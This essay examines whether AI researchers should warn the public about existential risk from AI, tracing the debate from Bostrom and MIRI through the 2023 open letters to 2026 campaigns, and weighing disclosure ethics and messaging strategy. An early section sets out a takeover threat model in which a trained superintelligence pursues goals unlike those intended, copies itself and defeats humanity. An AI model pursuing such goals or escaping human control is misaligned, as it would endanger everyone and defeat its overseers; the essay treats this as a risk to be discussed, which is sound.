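# Should the general public be told about AI existential risk before there is a clear path to victory?

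## The question, and how the field's answer has changed

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of humanity's future. They have no agreed plan for preventing this, and for years they have argued over what to tell the general public in the meantime. Some advise against warning the public without a workable plan, because they fear it would do no good and might do harm. Others answer that people have a right to the warning whether or not there is a plan, or that no plan can succeed without broad public support. For most of two decades the cautious view prevailed in practice, although anyone who looked could find the arguments. Practice changed in 2023, and by late 2026 the warning was routine news in several languages.

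### Terms, and the argument for catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example by living forever under machines it could not overrule. Bostrom did not count a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style state that lasted ten years, because humanity could recover from either. His later paper, *Existential Risk*, refers to the potential for "desirable" development, which makes clear that the definition depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having.

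Risk in this sense depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk because the disaster had some probability given what was known then. For the same reason, it can be right to warn the public about a disaster that was never going to happen.

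Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A path to victory is a plan, technical or political, that would probably avert the catastrophe if people carried it out. It might be an alignment method that works on systems smarter than the engineers who build them, or a treaty that stops anyone from building such systems until that method exists. A treaty could be well designed and still lack the support it needs from governments and voters, so for people who favour one, winning public support is part of the plan.

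The argument for catastrophe starts with how modern AI is made. Engineers train it rather than write it line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to give it something that works like a goal, in the sense that a chess program plays as if it wanted to win. That goal may only resemble the one the engineers intended, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but left humans with a craving for ice cream. In a weak system the mismatch does little harm. A superintelligence with strange goals might have no reason to keep humans around. It could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human would anticipate, and humans would get no second attempt if they lost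 a conflict with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, make the starkest version of this argument. Kraus (2025) reviewed their book for the legal and security site Lawfare, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and found the case vivid but unproven. He wrote that it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. He noted that AI developers can stop the process, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with evolution, and that defenders could use cheap AI models to watch over more capable ones. On the third question, he argued that job losses, scams or bioterrorism might alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and that this alarm might push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares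 doubt it because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. The probability of catastrophe may therefore depend partly on what the public hears and does about it, and anyone who thinks that probability is more than negligible faces the question of what to tell people.

### Four acts and three audiences

"Telling the public" covers at least four different acts, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. The least demanding is not lying when asked. If a neighbour asks whether AI could end badly, a researcher says what she believes. Publishing openly means putting the argument where anyone can read it, without doing much to promote it. Seeking a mass audience takes additional work and money, for example to produce a trade book or an article in a news magazine. Campaigning adds a demand, such as a halt to some kind of research, and asks the audience to press for it.

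People often conflate building a movement, campaigning for a law and explaining the problem to the public without noticing. In a blog post, *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) asked whether the field needed a grassroots movement. A week later, in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, he described the same query as one about "public outreach". His correspondents had told him that nobody yet knew what to ask governments for, and that regulation might restrict careful developers while careless ones went ahead. These are objections to campaigning for a law in 2017, but they give little reason not to explain the problem to a general reader.

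Warnings about AI risk also have three audiences. Researchers might solve the technical problem or decline to build the dangerous system. Officials can regulate, fund and negotiate. Everyone else can vote, protest, choose what to buy and refuse to cooperate, and can give officials a reason to act or to hold back. A person may speak frankly to one audience and say less to another, and the field has treated each one differently. According to Freitas-Groff, most people working on AI safety in 2017 thought even outreach to elites should wait.

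Four positions recur in the debate:

- Tell everyone now, because people have a right to know of a danger to their lives, or because only public pressure can bring about the measures that would avert it.
- Tell officials and AI developers first, because they can act on technical detail that a mass audience may garble.
- Tell the public only once there is a plan, because alarm without a remedy is wasted or does damage.
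- Do not tell the public, because the claim is false, or because it distracts from harms that AI does already or will do soon.

MIRI's leadership explained in the institute's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had come to believe everyone should be told about the risk now. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a note to the same document. She thought empirically grounded arguments for government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public, and she expected little from regulation in the following one to three years. The commentator Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he considers the field's best assets to be its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and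 he worries that a badly run popular movement would ruin both.

*The Social Alignment Problem*, a forum essay, grants that it is reasonable to ask whether now is the time to go public, but points out that the question assumes there will be a right time later. A campaign can take months to plan, so people who favor waiting for that time have reason to start preparing before it comes.

Some people who object to the message itself are warning about other AI dangers. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who once worked on safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complains that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her example, reported in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* (2026), a Romanian digest of a WIRED article, is the use of AI models in running nuclear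 systems, where she foresees catastrophic failures. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who raises no such alternative danger, has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", as quoted by Transformer.

### In the open and little read, 2000 to 2014

The people who feared AI did not keep the danger secret before ChatGPT, contrary to a common belief that its release forced them to disclose it. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, initially to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He came to think this was wholly wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

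Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian group interested in future technologies, and then shared a fuller version with its online readers. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked them for comments and suggestions. The finished paper, published in a journal in 2002, lists ways intelligent life could end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Bostrom's example is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked.

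Bostrom's first policy recommendation was to build up public awareness "so that constructive political debate about possible countermeasures becomes possible", although he had no remedy for badly programmed superintelligence to offer at the time. Elsewhere in the paper, he used a hypothetical case about nanotechnology to argue that democracies would find it hard to act decisively before a visible disaster unless the public already understood the matter, and that they could not wait for the disaster because it might be the end. The idea that warning the public is part of addressing the risk is therefore about as old as the field's vocabulary.

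Few people read Bostrom on existential risk. He remarked that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He also argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it could help reduce the other existential risks, and he did not call for people to stop building AI. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI worked on building communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning. Its people published their arguments openly but made little attempt to reach a mass audience.

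The danger of AI became public knowledge in 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller. The book claims that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Its central idea is the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon surpasses the human mind by many orders of magnitude. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls the book a dense meditation and its success a curiosity. According to Transformer, the worry had previously been confined to a small world of blogs, and the book was part of the motive for founding OpenAI.

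### Research first

The field did keep its strategy largely to itself. According to Transformer, researchers, company executives and the policymakers they had access to talked behind closed doors for years and deliberately left the public out. They feared that loud public or political attention might set off the race towards superintelligence that they wanted to prevent. Transformer's article calls for a mass movement, which gives its writer some reason to make the past look closed, but MIRI's own history supports this account. The institute worked from 2013 on the mathematical foundations of agents, then from 2017 to 2020 on more engineering-heavy alignment projects, and it says that its outreach went mostly to people who might do technical work. Freitas-Groff, arguing somewhat against the consensus in 2017, also described it as the view that only research was useful for the moment.

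Putting research before public outreach was a habit that nobody could enforce. Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in 2017 and Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, and Kraus lists both among the books on the catastrophic threats of future AI. Throughout the research-first years, general readers could buy books that made the argument.

The habit of keeping quiet weakened as research results proved disappointing. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced online that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Kraus notes, but its pessimism was sincere. It said that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that survival was unattainable. Yudkowsky also rejected the practice of keeping quiet to avoid frightening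 people. Others had given the lack of a plan as their reason for silence, but he thought it was a reason to speak, because there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt.

### The year of the letter, the article and the statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months people outside the field were asking about AI existential risk. Three public texts followed in the spring of 2023, with different descriptions of the danger and different requests.

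The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. When Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The count on the institute's page later reached 31,810, and the prominent signatories listed there include Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Prize, the highest award in computer science. The demand was specific and modest, and people could sign without agreeing on what would happen if nobody paused.

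Yudkowsky thought it too little and said so that month in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He expected that if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die shortly afterwards. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement enforced by governments. Even sympathetic readers had trouble with the enforcement. On a forum for effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning), one reader felt the need to explain that Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt a policy of striking a rogue data centre if necessary, and was not calling for a strike now. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who had known nothing about AI, was among those who came across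 it. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

Then, in May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it had kept the statement short to make this easier. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems, signed it along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The statement used the word "extinction", which the March letter's headline demand had avoided. It proposed no policy, which is probably why the heads of companies that would have had to obey a pause could sign it.

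MIRI's staff found the public and policymakers more receptive that year than they had expected, and thought the reactions of non-specialists were "pretty reasonable". Its chief executive attended a United States Senate forum that opened with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asking those present for their probability of doom. These are the impressions of people who had just begun to speak and were pleased to find listeners, and they do not measure what the listeners went on to believe. They were still enough for the institute to make policy and public communication its top priorities, ahead of research.

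The rest of the field followed unevenly. In 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed about the mistakes their community was making. According to Transformer, their most common complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. A couple of respondents criticised the urge to dismiss public outreach in favour of technical problems. The sample was small, but the respondents were insiders describing their own community's faults.

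### From the book to the family letter

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a broad audience with its conclusion in the title and a large online supplement that answers objections. They called for a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. In the terms used above, they were both seeking a mass audience and campaigning for a demand, although their institute had spent most of its history addressing technical people.

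Soares went on a national tour for the book. In February 2026 he and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The turnout was small even though Yudkowsky's article had led TIME's traffic for a week and the book had been promoted nationally, which suggests that a message can reach a mass audience without moving many people to act.

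Warnings from inside the industry grew blunter as the year went on. In September a researcher at Anthropic warned of human extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field backed him up, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". At the end of November Nikola Jurkovic of METR, which tests advanced AI systems for danger, posted an open Thanksgiving letter on X to his family and the world. Kumar (2026) described it to Hindi readers in *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027!*. Jurkovic had worried about AI for years and now felt it was his responsibility to tell people in time. He wrote that this was the first Thanksgiving when he was not sure he would see the next. He expected humanity to die out or lose control to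 machines before the end of 2030 unless development slowed.

### What remains in dispute

The Indian press has published a METR employee's family letter, and a Romanian agency has summarised expert disputes over extinction, so specialists can no longer keep the matter among themselves. The question has shifted from whether to tell the public at all to how much to say, how bluntly to say it, and what to demand.

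Leicht and the organisers disagree about how a mass movement would change the message. Leicht expects a populist movement to drop existential risk in favour of demands that rally people, such as bans on new data centres or rules on child safety. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the law. He thinks that if people worried about extinction stay out of politics, legislators will ignore their concerns. Neither can point to a large movement against AI risk that has already been through this, so both are extrapolating from other causes.

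Even people who want to warn the public loudly disagree about how blunt to be. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called it a proper reaction to the AI race to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". He said that he regretted the wording. The worry that such language could encourage violence became less hypothetical in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. Candour also produces conflicting messages, because people's private beliefs about the size and kind of the risk vary enormously. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, a confidence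 that Kraus considers premature. A colleague who put the chance at five per cent would be just as candid in saying so, but the message would be much less alarming.

Campaigners have not settled on a demand either. Their proposals include a six-month pause, an indefinite moratorium and MIRI's fallback, an "off switch". The switch would consist of the laws and technical means to halt a dangerous project, put in place now in case governments later decide they need them. Sherman wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, and would start with what families already dislike about AI, such as chatbots and data centres near schools. Jurkovic asked his readers to press politicians for international rules and to talk about the danger with friends and family. He also advised them to keep some cash at home, along with two weeks' food and drinking water.

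## The duty to tell the truth

In his Thanksgiving letter, Nikola Jurkovic treated telling people about the danger as a responsibility. Many people share the intuition behind this. If somebody learns of a threat to your life, they ought to tell you, even if neither of you can do much about it. Applied to AI, the intuition becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people who study AI believe that it may kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity.
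2. The people at risk have not agreed to run that risk.
3. People have a claim to know about grave risks that others impose on them.
4. They keep that claim even when nobody has a remedy.
5. Therefore those who believe in the danger should tell the public about it.

This argument does not depend on the warning doing any good. Someone who would rather wait for a plan has to show that one of the argument's premises is false, or that something else outweighs the public's claim to be told.

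### Belief, consent and the claim to know

The duty to warn depends on what speakers believe, so it can apply even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who smells gas should tell the neighbours before she has found a leak. But sincere belief is not enough, because then anyone who expected a catastrophe would have a duty to warn the public, however baseless the fear. The belief needs some evidence, and the speaker must be willing to hear objections. The fear of AI met that standard by 2023 at the latest, when the heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Honesty also requires a speaker who knows that other experts reject her view to say so, however confident she is.

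The public clearly never agreed to the risk, but whether this matters is more debatable, since societies often impose risks on people without asking each of them. Airliners, for example, fly over houses without the owners' individual consent. The usual defence is that elected governments accept such risks on everyone's behalf, and that voters can change the rules if they dislike them. This works only if voters know roughly what the risk is. People who live under a flight path know that aeroplanes sometimes crash, but someone can use a chatbot to write a letter without learning that some of the people who build chatbots fear human extinction. Even a person who thinks individual consent is unnecessary therefore has a reason to want the public informed.

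Whoever creates a danger has the strongest duty to disclose it. A factory that leaks solvent into a river owes the town downstream an explanation. A chemist who happens to notice the smell has only the duty anyone has to warn people in danger, and it weakens the more he would lose by speaking. Executives and engineers at AI companies are in the factory's position, so if they believe in the danger, they owe the public more than anyone else does, including the staff of a nonprofit such as MIRI, who are in the chemist's position. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* and the discussion beneath it, Soares (2025) imagined a candid executive saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and that he is trying to build it anyway because he thinks he will do it better than the next guy. Soares called the statement courageous and the conduct perhaps a bit cowardly.

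A citizen may be entitled to an honest answer without being entitled to have anyone seek her out to tell her. But the right to an answer is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is a question to ask. This is a reason to do more than publish openly. Bostrom and MIRI published their work for years, and few people read it.

### Secret morality and the publicity test

Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether a policy can be right if it works only while the people it affects don't find out about it. In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test applies to political principles and can show that a principle is unjust, but not that it is just.

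Suppose a researcher hides her belief that AI may kill people because she does not want them to interfere with her work. Her principle seems to fail Kant's test, since announcing it would defeat it, but a principle can have this feature and still be fair. If police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, they would find nobody at home, yet no one thinks that this makes the raid unjust. The police can still announce the general rule that they sometimes raid criminals without notice.

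A cautious researcher can also say openly that she will not campaign until she knows what to ask for, because a campaign with the wrong demand might do harm. Freitas-Groff published very similar reasons in 2017. She can be equally open that she withholds technical details that would help somebody build a dangerous system. Kant's test therefore allows waiting and some secrecy, but it rules out a policy that succeeds only if the public mistakes part of what the experts believe for all of it.

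The classic defence of secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian philosopher who judged actions by their effect on general happiness. In *Methods of Ethics*, he concluded that it may be right to do and privately recommend "what it would not be right to advocate openly". He added that people who think secrecy can make an action right should keep that opinion fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to enlightened colonial officials managing the natives. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences seems committed to allowing some such secrecy. Hooker replies to them in *Publicity in morality* that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to one another.

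Sidgwick thought the exception would rarely apply, so it gives limited support to an AI researcher who stays silent. He compared lying with celibacy. Society can openly allow people to stay single, he argued, because the urge to marry is natural and does not weaken when some people ignore it. But if society openly allowed people to lie whenever they liked, the reluctance to lie would fade. A liar who relies on other people's honesty therefore has to keep his exemption secret, and Sidgwick doubted that a conscientious person could often be sure of doing no harm that way. People in AI safety have argued about their own reticence on public websites, so they no longer have the secrecy that the exception requires, if they ever did.

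Two of John Rawls's ideas about publicity have different implications for disclosure. He wanted principles of justice that would still work when everybody knew them and knew that everybody else did, which favours disclosure. But he also thought that citizens who want to use political power should give only reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A Christian who opposes abortion on religious grounds would need a different argument for a legal ban. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics call this insincere because it invites people to offer arguments they do not find persuasive themselves.

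Someone who fears extinction but talks to legislators about deepfakes is open to the same charge, and Rawls gives her only a partial excuse. Every reasonable citizen values survival, so appealing to the risk of extinction is not sectarian in the way that appealing to a religious doctrine is. Rawls did ask citizens to avoid controversial science when they argue about the basic terms of political life, and the science of superintelligence is controversial. That may be a difficulty if she wants to argue for a coercive treaty, but she can still tell people what she thinks will happen.

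There is still a respectable case for some private deliberation. James Madison thought the delegates who wrote the American constitution were more open to argument because they met in private. If they had first committed themselves in public, he wrote, they would have felt bound to stick to their positions. The political theorist Jon Elster suggests that people who draft constitutions should deliberate privately in committee and then publicly in full assembly. Researchers can reasonably ask for the same privacy while they work out whether AI is dangerous, but it is harder to justify for a conclusion they reached years ago.

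### Telling patients about an incurable illness

Doctors had to decide what to tell people in the absence of a cure long before AI researchers did, and American doctors reversed their answer in less than 20 years. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the physicians he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital, and 97 per cent of those who replied preferred to tell. Only 264 of the 699 doctors replied, and those who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if all the others preferred not to tell, more than a third of the hospital's doctors favoured telling, compared with about a tenth in Oken's survey.

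Both groups gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy, though one generation had apparently concluded from it that patients could not bear the truth and the next that they could. Novack's team concluded that doctors were still relying on personal conviction rather than on properly designed studies. This should worry anyone whose career of talking to people about AI has made them sure that the public will panic or that it will respond sensibly.

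The history does not settle whether patients' right to know depends on there being a remedy, because cancer treatment improved between the two surveys. Doctors may have begun to tell patients partly because they had more to offer them. If so, their example favours waiting. However, American doctors now generally expect to tell patients about incurable cancers too. A dying patient can use the truth to decide whether to make a will, refuse a painful treatment, or spend her remaining time with her children. People who learned of a danger from AI could also change how they live, and some could help look for the remedy, which few cancer patients can do.

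American law lets doctors withhold information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, an exception known as the therapeutic privilege. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court accepted that news might leave some patients too distraught to make a rational decision, but it refused to let a doctor keep quiet merely because the patient might turn down a treatment the doctor thinks she needs. Applied to AI, the privilege might excuse withholding the news from people it would seriously harm, though how often it would do so is a question for psychologists. The privilege would not excuse a researcher who stays silent because he fears that voters will demand a moratorium he dislikes.

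The comparison fails in one important respect, which is that a patient can choose whether to hear the truth. A good doctor finds out how much she wants to know before saying anything. A newspaper can't ask each reader first, so a front-page warning reaches children and anxious people along with everyone who would want it. A doctor is also usually more certain about a tumour than anyone is about superintelligence. And mentioning a tumour doesn't make it grow, whereas some people fear that talk of powerful AI encourages others to build it.

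People cannot decline a public warning, but this matters mostly for the form the warning should take. Someone who opens a book about extinction has chosen to read it and can put it down, whereas someone waiting for a bus has not chosen to see the poster opposite. A person who takes the medical comparison seriously might therefore support books, articles and honest answers to questions, but hesitate over advertisements designed to be unavoidable.

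### Lying, withholding and watering down

Suppose a policy adviser thinks AI has a one in three chance of killing everyone. If a senator asks her about the risk and she tells him it is negligible, she is lying. If she replies that she would rather not give an estimate, she is withholding her view. If she says AI might help terrorists make a weapon, and lets him believe this is her main worry, she is watering down her view. If he never asks and she never raises the subject, she is failing to volunteer her view.

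The philosopher Sissela Bok distinguished sharply between lying and keeping quiet. In *Lying* (1978) she defined a lie as a statement intended to deceive, and she thought that every lie needs a justification that reasonable people could accept if they heard it. In *Secrets* (1982) she did not presume that keeping a secret is wrong, because people need some control over what others know of their thoughts and plans. She was much more suspicious of secrecy by people who hold power over others.

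By this standard, the adviser would need an extraordinary excuse to give a false answer. Openly refusing to give an estimate is usually acceptable, because the senator knows he has not had an answer and can ask somebody else. Watering down her answer is close to lying, because he leaves with a false belief that she meant him to have. Failing to volunteer her view is innocent if she is a guest at a dinner party, but much less so if her job is to tell the senator about the dangers of AI.

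Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, both then at the London AI company Conjecture, rejected such distinctions in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever your intentions. They were attacking people in AI safety who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly endorsed milder measures. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that everyone who hid their support for stopping made it harder for others to state theirs. As a result, they said, people had often told them that theirs was a minority view in AI safety.

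Alfour, in *On Lies and Liars*, later defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers omissions, misdirection and self-deception, as when a colleague who has missed four of his own deadlines confidently sets a fifth. Alfour accepted that it can be right to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is, or to strangers who pry into your private life. But he thought the standard should be far higher when the subject is human extinction, and that people who tolerate lying get more of it. Sidgwick had made nearly the same point about the reluctance to lie.

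A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most people do not use the word "lie" in this way, and that "mislead" would have been fairer. He also argued that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she does not hide her preference for $20. This narrows the charge that Leahy and Gabe can fairly make, because an adviser may honestly support a weak AI bill if she does not pretend to think it is strong enough.

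Commenters also disputed whether people were hiding their views. Paul Christiano, whom the post accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult. Another commenter, a friend of many of the accused, said that they often did not hold the belief they were supposedly hiding. Many of them thought that measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent. Leahy and Gabe relied largely on private conversations that nobody else could check.

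Readers of the post disagreed about whether Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, had answered a senator honestly. At a hearing, the senator asked three witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI, and Matheny said he did not know. One reader thought this would count as a lie on a strict definition. Another thought the senator had mainly asked how soon such risks might arise, which Matheny could honestly not know. A third thought Matheny had avoided the question, which this reader called hiding rather than lying. All three were guessing at what Matheny privately believed, and he may have answered truthfully.

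The public's claim to know therefore rules out lying about the risk or deliberately watering it down, for nearly everyone. It also rules out silence for people who build AI systems or whose job is to advise the public or its representatives about them. Other worried researchers ought to answer questions honestly and may publish what they think, but the argument does not oblige them to campaign.

### Blunt speech as a strategy

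MIRI arrived at candour mainly by asking what would work. Its aim, according to its 2024 communications strategy, is to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Well-meaning people had advised its staff to be more diplomatic, to save up credibility, and to stay within the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians will consider. MIRI gave three reasons for declining:

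- Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but say something milder in public. This leaves a gap for a group that says the whole thing.
- Audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and can tell when somebody is manipulating them.
- The measures that MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message could motivate anyone to take them.

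The first reason holds only while other groups remain diplomatic, since a tenth blunt organisation would add less than the first such organisation. MIRI regards the third reason, which follows from the size of its demand, as probably the most important. A group that wants companies to publish safety reports could accept all of MIRI's reasoning and still choose to speak diplomatically. MIRI expected that some people would take its staff less seriously or stop inviting them in the short term. It also admitted that the effect of its interviews and articles was hard to measure.

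Mitch, a former high school English teacher who joined MIRI's communications team, described its working rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* (2024). Staff avoid euphemisms, label their guesses as guesses, and try to sound exactly as alarmed as they think the situation warrants. If they ask for a halt that might last decades, they are not hoping to settle for less. These rules made writing slow, and Mitch found the team's output disappointing. Another difficulty was that readers are so used to salesmanship that they may suspect a hidden motive when a MIRI writer is engaging, and discount what they read.

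Soares argues that listeners pick up social cues, so someone who sounds ashamed of fearing AI teaches them that the fear is shameful. He defines courage as plainly naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. He describes a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

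His other evidence is the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. Soares found this much better than he had expected, and he says openly how the sample was filtered. Most of the famous people they emailed cold did not answer, and most elected officials declined to comment. Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but at that point none would do so publicly. The endorsements show that some serious people will listen to a blunt message, though the politicians' public silence suggests that repeating it was still risky for them.

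Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 disagree about what the bill's failure showed. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised the friends drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction and to include enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law.

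Soares concluded that the message had been too timid. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to J. D. Vance, who said that it would entrench existing companies. Neither man seemed to have understood that anyone was worried about extinction. Soares thought this was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners can sense the inconsistency. But Cruz and Vance are national politicians and did not veto the bill, so their remarks are little evidence of why it failed in California. The remarks also cannot show that a franker bill would have done better, since it would have given its opponents more to attack.

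Soares accepts that he and his friend each read the episode as support for what they already believed. When the endorsements for the book came in, the friend admitted they were "slightly breaking" his model of what Washington would tolerate. He added that courage which works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. AI had also become far more capable by then, which may have changed minds regardless of how anyone spoke.

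The first commenter on Soares's essay accepted its advice about courage but would not treat it as a duty. He did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, but he thought the threat was real and society should do more about it, and he was happy to say so without embarrassment. He was not convinced, however, that you should always share your concerns. Soares had shown how to speak once you have decided to, but the decision itself needed a separate argument. Another commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener has never thought about it, because the listener may feel stupid or take the speaker for an ideologue. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find a claim more obvious than they do.

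### Leading with something other than extinction

Many people who fear extinction prefer to talk to outsiders about something more familiar, such as lost jobs, bioterrorism or deepfakes. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, gives four objections:

- It is dishonest, and people notice. Arguments about a problem that the speaker considers secondary tend not to quite make sense, and listeners conclude that he is confused or hiding something.
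- It is probably unnecessary. In Soares's experience, officials respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence than to an attempt to steer them towards deepfakes.
- It leads to the wrong policies. Rules that deal with deepfakes, or even with bioterrorism, will not stop a company from building superintelligence.
- It takes too long. There may not be time to start with familiar problems and bring people round to superintelligence over many years.

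Soares adds that he has watched acquaintances in Washington warn about chatbot-assisted bioterrorism for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. His own approach hasn't achieved this either, since no government has agreed to the treaty he wants.

In August 2026, by contrast, people who hope for a mass movement argued that extinction is the wrong opening if you want large numbers of people to sign, vote and turn up, though they accept that it may be the right subject for a private meeting with a legislator. They cite a British trial in which extinction moved people to act less than any other AI harm tested. They also compare a February 2026 protest in London by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures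 and the project was dropped. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, but the difference is in the direction they would expect.

They also respond to the worry about wrong policies. Independent testing, incident reporting and outside audits would help with both ordinary harms from AI and the most dangerous systems, so if the public demands these measures because of one, it may also get protection from the other. Their model is the campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, which began with what Instagram had shown her and ended in a law that regulates online platforms generally. They concede that nobody has yet shown that public anger about AI can broaden in the same way.

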